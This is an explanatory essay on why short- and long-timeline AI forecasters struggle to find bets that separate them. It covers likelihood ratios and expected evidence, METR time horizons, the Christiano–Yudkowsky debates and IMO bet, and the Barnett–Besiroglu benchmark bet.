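# Why short- and long-timeline AI forecasters struggle to name observations that would separate them

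## What an observation must do to separate two forecasts

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will become capable enough to transform society. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human cognitive work, or transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters' dates differ by decades. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives two examples. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. People in the field call a median within about ten years a short timeline and a median several decades away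 a long one.

Since 2021, short- and long-timeline forecasters have tried more than once in public to find a nearer event on which they would bet against each other. Most of these attempts produced little. Part of the reason is mathematical, and explaining it takes only a few ideas from probability, most of which Alan Turing was using to break ciphers in 1941.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a spread of probability over many years, so a single year summarizes it poorly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines, publishes his full probability curve for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord describes it, the curve peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some year after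 2050. Ord's own curve for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He also overlays three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Their medians are far apart, but the curves have the same lopsided shape and cover many of the same years.

Two people can agree about next year and still have median dates for AGI that are decades apart. Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each estimate the hazard, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Both put it at 2% for next year. Ben thinks it will stay at 2% indefinitely. Ana thinks it will climb by three percentage points a year because she expects AI to speed up its own development. Ana's median falls in the seventh year and Ben's in the thirty-fifth, but a first year without AGI would not favor either forecast, because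 both gave it the same probability.

Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is a separate question from arrival. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the two separately in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a median of mid-2032 for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year, and a 60% chance within three. Someone else could accept both takeoff figures and expect the automated coder in 2060. The two questions are related, because people who believe AI will accelerate AI research tend to forecast both earlier arrival and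 faster takeoff, as with Ana's rising hazard. But an observation that settled the speed of takeoff could leave a dispute about arrival unresolved.

### How much one result counts

The basic measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave it. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* illustrates it with a murder mystery. If Professor Plum were the killer, there is a 25% chance he would have used a knife. If Mrs White were the killer, the chance is 5%. A knife wound therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of Plum. It doesn't matter that neither suspect was likely to choose a knife, because only the ratio counts.

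A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and two-thirds means odds of 2. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Statisticians often take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the multiplication into addition, and call the result the weight of evidence. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds in favour of one side. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing preferred base 10 and called a tenth of his unit the deciban.

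Suppose now that Ana gives some event next year a 60% chance and Ben gives it 50%.

| What happens | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Likelihood ratio, Ana to Ben | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 60% | 50% | 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 | log₂ 1.2 = 0.26 bits for Ana |
| It does not occur | 40% | 50% | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 | log₂ 0.8 = −0.32, so 0.32 bits for Ben |

An undecided onlooker would move from 50% to about 55% in Ana's favour if the event occurred, and to about 44% if it did not. Both shifts are very small. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* gives the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive as roughly one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4. Ben's gain in the second row is exactly 5 to 4, and Ana's in the first row is smaller.

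Before the result is in, the quantity of interest is the expected evidence, the average number of bits the observation will yield if one side's probabilities are right. For an event to which Ana gives probability p and Ben gives q, and supposing that Ana is right, it is

p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Turing computed the same quantity to judge in advance whether a codebreaking procedure was worth running. Here it comes to 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322, or about 0.03 bits. The figure is almost the same if Ben is right. On average, it would take about 34 such questions to yield one bit and about 115 to reach odds of ten to one.

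Even that is optimistic, for two reasons. First, weights of evidence add up only when the results are independent given either forecaster's view. Ten benchmark scores that all jump because one company released one new model are closer to one observation than to ten. Second, the total is noisy. Good calls the variance of the weight of evidence "disconcertingly large" in radar work and says the same of Turing's codebreaking. In the invented case, if Ana is right, the total from 34 independent questions still favors Ben about one time in four.

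### A test that can help must be able to hurt

It is tempting for either side to name only the results that would vindicate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and on reasoning, set out what is wrong with this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. If the accused woman was afraid, her fear proved her guilt; if she was calm, that proved it too, since witches put on a bold front. Probability theory rules this out. For any claim H and any observation E,

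P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the result, weighted by how likely each result is. The undecided onlooker in the example above gives the event a 55% chance, halfway between Ana and Ben. The onlooker's belief therefore has a 55% chance of rising to 54.5% and a 45% chance of falling to 44.4%, which averages to the 50% they started with.

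A forecaster therefore cannot expect new evidence, on average, to move their forecast in a known direction. Someone who expects next year's models to shorten their timelines on average has a reason to shorten them today. But the possible shifts can differ in size. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within ten years a 40% chance and is 90% sure that a certain milestone will be reached next year. If reaching it would raise the 40% to 42%, then missing it must lower the 40% to 22%, because 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 22 = 40. So a forecaster with short timelines who treats rapid progress on some test as strong support must treat slow progress as evidence against short timelines, and the more confidently they predicted rapid progress, the stronger that evidence must be.

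### What a bet reveals

Bets are attractive in this debate because the stakes imply a probability. Suppose Ana thinks the event is 60% likely and Ben thinks it is 50% likely. If Ana stakes $55 that it will occur against Ben's $45 that it will not, she breaks even at a probability of 55/(55 + 45), or 55%. Given their forecasts, each expects to gain $5. They would both expect to gain at any break-even point between their two probabilities.

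An outsider learns from the bet only that Ana's probability is above 55% and Ben's is below it. Ana would have taken the same bet at 56% or at 99%, and finding out which is closer to her view would mean changing the stakes until one of them refused. The amount at risk also has no effect on the strength of the evidence. If they had bet $55,000 against $45,000, a win for Ana would still provide 0.26 bits.

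A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. Good notes that what a person should do usually depends on utilities as well as probabilities, and money may not be worth the same in both outcomes. If Ana thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to her if the event occurs, then at 60% she should turn down the $55 bet, and the highest break-even point she should accept is about 43%. An outsider who inferred her probability from the bets she accepts would place it below Ben's. The distortion grows the more the event resembles AGI itself, because a person who expects AGI to upend the economy has little use for winnings that arrive with it. People may also refuse because the money sits idle for years, the other party may not pay, or an eager offer may mean that the other party knows something they don't.

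### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most of the events people propose to bet on are benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models and track progress over time. In a timelines dispute, it serves as a proxy milestone, a measurable stand-in for progress towards AGI.

Recent forecasts rely most on a proxy called the time horizon, introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*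 (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the original trend as a doubling every four months.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a run of quick doublings in the easier range is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. At the upper end of the scale, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their November update added longer,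 more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR staff judged none of the designs useful.

People who accept every point on the chart can still make very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates METR's trend, and one of its parameters sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and treats this sensitivity as a flaw in the model. It may be one, but it also fits the disagreement between Ana and Ben, who could accept all the same data to date and differ only over how the trend will curve.

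### Three conditions

The two sides have to give the event clearly different probabilities. If Ana says 90% and Ben says 10%, a single result provides about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, more than eighty times as much as the 60–50 question. But a large ratio between their probabilities is not enough. If Ana gives an event 3% and Ben gives it 1%, its occurrence would triple the odds in her favour, but it will almost certainly not occur, so the expected evidence is only about 0.02 bits. Likewise, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, scores a question highly only if the forecaster thinks the event has a meaningful chance of happening and would change their view of the final outcome if it did.

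The event also has to resolve well before the outcome in dispute, or it comes too late to guide anybody. This is hard to combine with the need for different probabilities. Ana and Ben agree on the first year. After three years, Ana's chance that AGI has arrived is 14% and Ben's is 6%. They differ widely only around the seventh year, when the chances are 56% and 13%. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. To separate the forecasts sooner, an observation has to be some sign that comes before AGI and to which the two forecasters already assign different probabilities.

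Finally, both sides have to accept the result, which depends partly on careful wording. McCaslin and colleagues use "operationalising" to mean turning a phrase like "major progress" into a criterion that leaves no room for later dispute about what counts as major. Competitions with a date and a marking scheme work well for this. That is one attraction of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

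Two forecasters can agree that something happened and still disagree about what it means. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's time horizons measure performance on benchmarks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in messy real work. He does not claim that METR miscounted. A forecaster who extrapolates the chart would take another doubling as evidence that automated research is near, while Naam would mostly see a wider gap between the chart and the workplace. The same study by McCaslin and colleagues has a measure for this, the value of discrimination, which compares how far apart two people are now with how far apart they expect to be once they know the answer. It is negative when they expect the answer to drive them further apart.

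## Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet, 2021–2025

In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI for several weeks on a chat server. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, published the transcripts. Each thought the other's view of the future fitted the present badly. Christiano kept asking for a bet that would test whose view fitted worse, and after a long search they agreed to bet on whether an AI would win gold in a mathematics competition for schoolchildren.

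Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about takeoff. This matters for timelines because the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected could begin in almost any year, while the one Christiano expected could begin only after years of visible economic change.

### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano had set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2021 output was growing by 3 or 4% a year, which would double it in about two decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean much faster growth. He reasoned that many people work on a valuable technology and soon make the easy improvements, so later progress comes in small steps. He therefore expected very useful AI to come before AI that could take over the world, and expected the latter to come from an industry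 already investing trillions of dollars. He associated big jumps with neglected fields, where a clever newcomer could still overtake everyone else.

Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September, then had a live exchange with Christiano. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought better AI would hardly affect the economy before then because regulation limits its use. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes years. He compared general intelligence to a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron yields 0.999 successors and runs away at 1.001. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but almost none of the human effect on the planet. He thought the AI that crossed the threshold could easily be an odd prototype that had never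 earned any money.

Commenting on a November conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, as defined by his own economic test, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the stranger world that Yudkowsky described. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of a fast takeoff, its arrival would have provided only about 1.7 bits of evidence in his favour. An event that could be observed sooner would be unlikely to provide more.

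### Surer of the end than of the road

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he was more confident about where AI would end up than about how it would get there. In another conversation, with Christiano and Cotra, he illustrated this with the first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer. Historians can now fit it into a long story about transport, but people at the time could not have predicted it by studying earlier vehicles.

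The position is coherent, just as a doctor may be sure that an illness will kill a patient but have no idea what will happen next month. But anyone who holds it has to spread their probability widely over what might happen in the next few years, so they have little to bet on. Christiano could accept that, but he objected to Yudkowsky claiming credit for predicting past progress. Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person who found *Takeoff Speeds* convincing had been caught flat-footed by recent breakthroughs, and he named DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Christiano replied that if they disagreed only about AGI itself, Yudkowsky should not say that his worldview had been making great predictions. Christiano was right on this point, since credit for foreseeing GPT-3 requires a probability stated before GPT-3.

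According to Yudkowsky, if progress is jerky, Christiano should win small points in most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back larger ones every year or two. Suppose, for example, that Christiano gives a large jump in some field a 10% chance this year and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. A jump would then gain Yudkowsky 1 bit, and no jump would gain Christiano 0.17 bits, so one jump would offset about six results without one. This scoring works only if both sides agree on what counts as a jump.

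### The argument over EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky said that a new result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI, and did so in a line of research he considered central to AGI. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, the DeepMind system it built on, had used 200 million.

The apparent 2,000-fold gain shrank when people looked into it, partly because MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores with its extra frames. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, calculated that on the 100,000-frame test EfficientZero had scored 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky reasonably objected that a ratio of scores means little and that the useful number is how many frames the older method would need to match EfficientZero's score. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated about four times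 as many. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, which made another fourfold gain look ordinary. He also found that the earlier record on this test belonged to a small academic group, and that combining the group's method with MuZero's was a fairly obvious way to beat both.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once the estimate fell to four. Yudkowsky agreed that the conversation should have paused there, because a fourfold gain over two years is the standard pace for software. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, which undercut the idea that outsiders had leapt past it. Christiano argued that the boring outcome had to count in his favor, since an exciting one would have counted against him. His argument followed Yudkowsky's own rule of conservation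 of expected evidence, and Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" on 26 November.

Nobody can say how much the point should count, because neither man had stated a probability in advance. Christiano said only that if DeepMind had already tried equally hard and failed, he might have given a new project of similar size a 10 to 20% chance of big progress. Yudkowsky partly blamed the winner's curse, meaning that the news a person picks out as most exciting usually looks less impressive later.

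### An offer to bet on almost anything

Christiano proposed stating predictions beforehand. He offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably in AI, and suggested language benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robots, translation, or which company would reach some goal first. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to identify a future event on which Christiano would have strong opinions. Whenever he tried, Christiano told him the current world was too unlike the conditions he expected around AGI.

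The complaint had some merit. Christiano ranked fields by how much work went into them. Learning Atari games from few frames was near the bottom, the language modelling of 2021 was much higher, and anything close to transformative AI would be far above both. He made his firmest predictions about the top of the scale, where a single counterexample would seriously challenge his worldview. But he put even language modelling three or four orders of magnitude below the semiconductor industry, so a failed prediction in 2021 would have done little to weaken his view.

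The offer was still genuine, and when Yudkowsky tried it, their forecasts agreed. He asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through machine translation. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly strong bilingual person typing as fast as they could, with little profit for the provider. Yudkowsky expected much the same on both counts.

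Christiano and colleagues also discussed a bet on many benchmarks at once. Cotra proposed betting that more than an agreed number of them would break upward from trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky predicted that he and Christiano would fail to agree on terms. He would point to a trend, Christiano would say that he expected it to continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend and that Christiano's theory required a different forecast. Each considered his own worldview normal and consistent with reality, so each would set his probabilities by looking at the data.

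Yudkowsky had a further reason to expect smooth benchmark trends. Researchers optimise for benchmarks, so scores can keep rising steadily while becoming worse measures of the ability that matters. Although he expected jumps in AI progress, he therefore expected few in the things that were easiest to measure. He suggested that he and Christiano would find it easier to bet if neither could see the graphs and each knew only the values for 2010 and 2011. That would also have required them to forget most of what they knew about the field, and Christiano did not pursue it. The proposal is still interesting because it would have made each man forecast from his theory instead of from the chart.

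Commenters on the September exchange drew different conclusions from the same smooth curve. Matthew Barnett posted a chart of how well successive language models had predicted the text of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of the trend, which he did not find very shocking. Gwern replied that nobody had been able to predict from the curve what GPT-3 would be able to do, such as pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano, since the surprising abilities had no known relation to the smooth line and were very hard to specify in advance.

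### Working backwards from the end

Since their forecasts differed about the end, Yudkowsky preferred to start there and look for earlier signs. He would feel that he was living a little more in Christiano's world once a company had invested more than $50 billion in one model, and much more so at $10 trillion. He would feel the same if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year, a figure he later gave as $10 million, or if the world economy doubled in any four-year period before the end. He pointed out that his list was flawed because it included only ways for Christiano to win and set no deadline for them.

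Yudkowsky repeated the examples under Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and Christiano rejected two of the three. He did not expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on training a single model before humanity had faced the danger of misaligned AI. After months of argument, Yudkowsky had still misjudged which events Christiano expected. Christiano would have considered less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, though he remarked that worldviews are seldom falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

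That left growth, on which Christiano made a counter-offer. He would bet that the economy would grow by at least about 10% a year for four years running before 2045. Yudkowsky would have trouble collecting, because if he was right, the growth would never come and then the world would end. Christiano had said in September, "you don't get to win until doom". He now suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked too close for four years of growth to fit in, for instance if output rose by 50% in one year after rising by less than 10% the year before. He called these terms unsatisfying. They were somewhat arbitrary, and the payment would arrive just before the end. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability of fast growth and made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

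Two other candidates came closer. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Yudkowsky could imagine a machine proving it while the economy carried on as usual, and he hoped Christiano would find this surprising. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky drew back, saying that his doubt was about the growth. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at only about 65% on long timelines and 40% if the end came within five years.

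The other candidate for a bet was how much a single invention could improve AI. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea improved AI as much as a fourfold increase in computing. Yudkowsky thought he would win that bet easily, and asked about the transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-3. Christiano looked up the original results and found efficiency gains of roughly a hundredfold for English-to-German translation and tenfold for English-to-French. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not expect more gains that large as fields became crowded. This was a real disagreement about the near future, but they got stuck on how to define it and did not make a bet. They would have had to settle whether six months of engineering counts as part of an idea, and whether to compare a new system with the best one from two years earlier or with a current rival.

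### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems a year. Researchers had issued a "grand challenge" to build an AI that could win gold. In the comments on the September exchange, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if an AI did this in 2024, and Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. Someone then reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 8% chance of the challenge being met by 2025, with a median of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% and committed himself to at least 16% by the end of 2025.

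Christiano first put the chance of gold at under 4% for the same period. He then went through ten past Olympiads and found that four problems out of six were often enough for gold, more often than he had remembered. In some years, such as 2011 and 2015, enough problems to win gold looked solvable by mechanical methods. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the year's hardest problem, chosen by a fixed rule. The revision halved the ratio between his forecast and Yudkowsky's, and cut the evidence they could expect from the outcome by more than half.

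| Christiano's figure, against Yudkowsky's 16% | If an AI wins gold | If none does | Expected evidence | Similar independent bets needed for 10:1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, before checking past papers | 2 bits for Yudkowsky | 0.19 bits for Christiano | 0.10 to 0.16 bits | 21 to 32 |
| 8%, after checking them | 1 bit for Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits for Christiano | 0.04 to 0.05 bits | 67 to 82 |

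In each range of expected evidence, the lower number applies if Christiano's probabilities are right and the higher one if Yudkowsky's are. With the final figures, the one bet they managed to make was expected to provide little more evidence than the invented 60–50 question between Ana and Ben. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow going and that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

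He also wrote in advance that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the conservation rule implies that a result short of gold should have lowered these probabilities to about 23.7% and 28.3%. A silver or bronze medal would change nothing, since he thought either was much more likely than gold.

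Christiano thought the bet mostly tested one of his intuitions about a field in which he had never worked. It had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It was also weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic impact, so the result would also be weak evidence on their main points of dispute, which were whether progress is smooth in crowded fields and whether investors pour money into important fields before AGI. Christiano believed that many other questions did bear on those points, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed.

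One commenter objected that even doubling the odds gave too much credit for a win, given how little effort either man had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, so the likelihood ratio applies to their theories only to the extent that they derived their probabilities from those theories.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level scores. Neither company had released its AI publicly before the first day of the competition, as the grand challenge required, but Yudkowsky had excluded that condition from his forecast at the start and Christiano had said he didn't care about it. When OpenAI announced its result, one commenter on Christiano's post thought it did not yet meet the standards of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it showed the technical capability Yudkowsky had forecast. A market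 on the question at the prediction site Manifold jumped to 93% and later resolved to yes, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, the hardest that year by Christiano's rule, so his 4% forecast for the hardest problem fared better than his 8% forecast for gold.

Yudkowsky had earned his one bit, enough to move an undecided onlooker from 50% to 67% in his favour. But others had made better forecasts than either man. Early in 2022 one trader had found the Manifold market at 58% and bet it down to 40%, and another commenter had put the chance at 30%. The gold medals favoured a 40% forecast over Yudkowsky's 16% by a ratio of 2.5, and his forecast over Christiano's by a ratio of only 2. They were therefore stronger evidence that both men had underestimated progress in machine mathematics than that one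 of them understood AI better. By then an onlooker had commented under the post that they had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement.

### Forecasts that have since come due

After the search for bets stalled, Yudkowsky urged Christiano to publish his view of the next five years, and Christiano posted a few forecasts in the comments. His median forecast was that in late 2026 automated solvers could solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and one easy type of inequality. He said he had guessed almost without thinking, and the forecast was far too low.

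Another miss was in the September exchange. Christiano thought Nvidia could not maintain the high markup on its AI chips, and he expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that $89 billion of that quarter's revenue came from data centres. Revenue does not measure markup, but a supplier losing market power would be unlikely to double its sales in a year. Yudkowsky earned no credit for the miss, because he had said he had no counterprediction.

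Investment has fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and predicted that it would rise to trillions before AI became capable of taking over the world. Yudkowsky said that trillions, with revenues to match, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026), reported the four companies' plans for a single year. That spending covers buildings and equipment of every kind, so the figure isn't a direct test. Neither man said how likely he thought such a figure was by 2026, and without those probabilities nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence it provides for one view over the other.

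The Riemann question is still open. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a result about a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, which falls well short of proving the hypothesis. World economic growth is also nowhere near a sustained 7%. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the hypothesis first, and told Yudkowsky he would not find that very surprising.

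## Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer to people with short timelines

Two months after Christiano published the Olympiad bet, the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) tried a quicker way to find opponents. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet against anyone who expected two or more of them soon. They posted the offer on LessWrong, a forum where many people with short timelines write, and two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu had both conceded by the end of 2023, two years before the earlier of the bet's two deadlines, and readers argued over whether their loss confirmed short timelines.

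### The claim and the terms

Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a LessWrong post from the same week, now titled *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). Its author was alarmed by several new results, including Google's language model PaLM, and saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. The post urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds work on AI risk, to raise the alarm. The day after the offer appeared, the author withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI.

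Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and feared that it would push EA leaders into acting hastily. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of the seven milestones would occur by a fixed date. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and asked for 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030.

| Milestone | What would count | Barnett's view of it in March 2023 |
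|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25% |
| A very large training run for one model | Over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would lose the bet |
| MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | Over 90%, without a calculator or code | About 80% of the problems were routine |
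| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level problems, with one answer each that passes every test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| Household robot | Loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of trials | He still thought he and Besiroglu were right |
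| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The offer's terms were unusually careful. They excluded results from models that had seen the test questions in training, and they defined human speed at doing the dishes using timings from a blog post.

### What the two takers had to believe

LessWrong user Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 to win $500. To expect a profit, Tomás B. had to put the chance of at least two milestones arriving by 2026 above 50%, and Helm-Burger had to put the chance of the same by 2030 above 75%.

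One commenter objected that these odds did not contradict the post, because its author had claimed a probability of about 30%, too low to justify a bet that breaks even at 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the bet as a test. Suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and is certain that it would bring at least two milestones with it. To reach 75% overall, they must also give the milestones a 64% chance of arriving without dangerous AI, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75. They could therefore expect to profit from the 2030 bet only if they thought the milestones would probably arrive anyway.

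Barnett also expected the milestones to arrive. When he made the 2030 bet, he wrote that he thought he would probably lose it. He took it because he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, which is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 25%. He therefore thought it between 50% and 75% likely that two or more milestones would arrive by 2030, and Helm-Burger thought it between 75% and 100% likely. The ratio of their probabilities was below 2, so a win for Helm-Burger would have provided less than one bit of evidence in his favour.

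Other readers disliked the stakes, because winnings that arrive with AGI may be worth little. One commenter noted that even a winner would earn 33% over nearly eight years (just under 4% a year), less than the commenter expected from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, and others suggested that the person doubting short timelines pay in advance, as the economist Bryan Caplan had done in a bet with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Another reader later wondered whether the lack of takers showed that people with short timelines did not really believe in them. Barnett instead attributed it to few people having looked at the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak some of them were, and he admitted that he had not either.

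### Two early concessions

In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. In response, Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, and by November he expected to lose. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU. The bet required more than 80% in every subject, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had managed it. That week a commenter suggested that Britain's plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would soon decide the bet. Barnett replied that the milestone concerned the cost of one training run, not of a machine, and added that he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

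Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023. He did not think he had lost yet, but he thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid Helm-Burger, whose bet still had years to run, and he reserved the right to reverse the payment if progress turned out unexpectedly slow.

Neither man had clearly lost when he conceded. In the month Besiroglu conceded, the best MATH score listed in Google's report *Gemini* (2023) was 53.2%, with GPT-4 at 52.9%, and the bet required 90%. A year later *HARP* (2024), a paper presenting a harder set of mathematics problems, listed 86.5% on MATH for Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 beat its predecessor in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but an improvement in a subject does not show that the score there passed 80%. The Olympiad gold medals came in July 2025. Three years after the offer,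 a commenter on the retracted post counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met and the robot and Tesla milestones as unmet, but did not mention the training run. If that count is right, Barnett and Besiroglu, who had already paid, would have lost the 2026 bet on its original terms.

### Milestones that were easier than they looked

Barnett gave two reasons for the loss in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. His timelines had been too long, and he had not thought carefully about the milestones or noticed that he should expect to lose unless progress slowed down a lot. Anyone who had extended the existing trends in April 2022 would have bet against him, whatever they thought about AGI.

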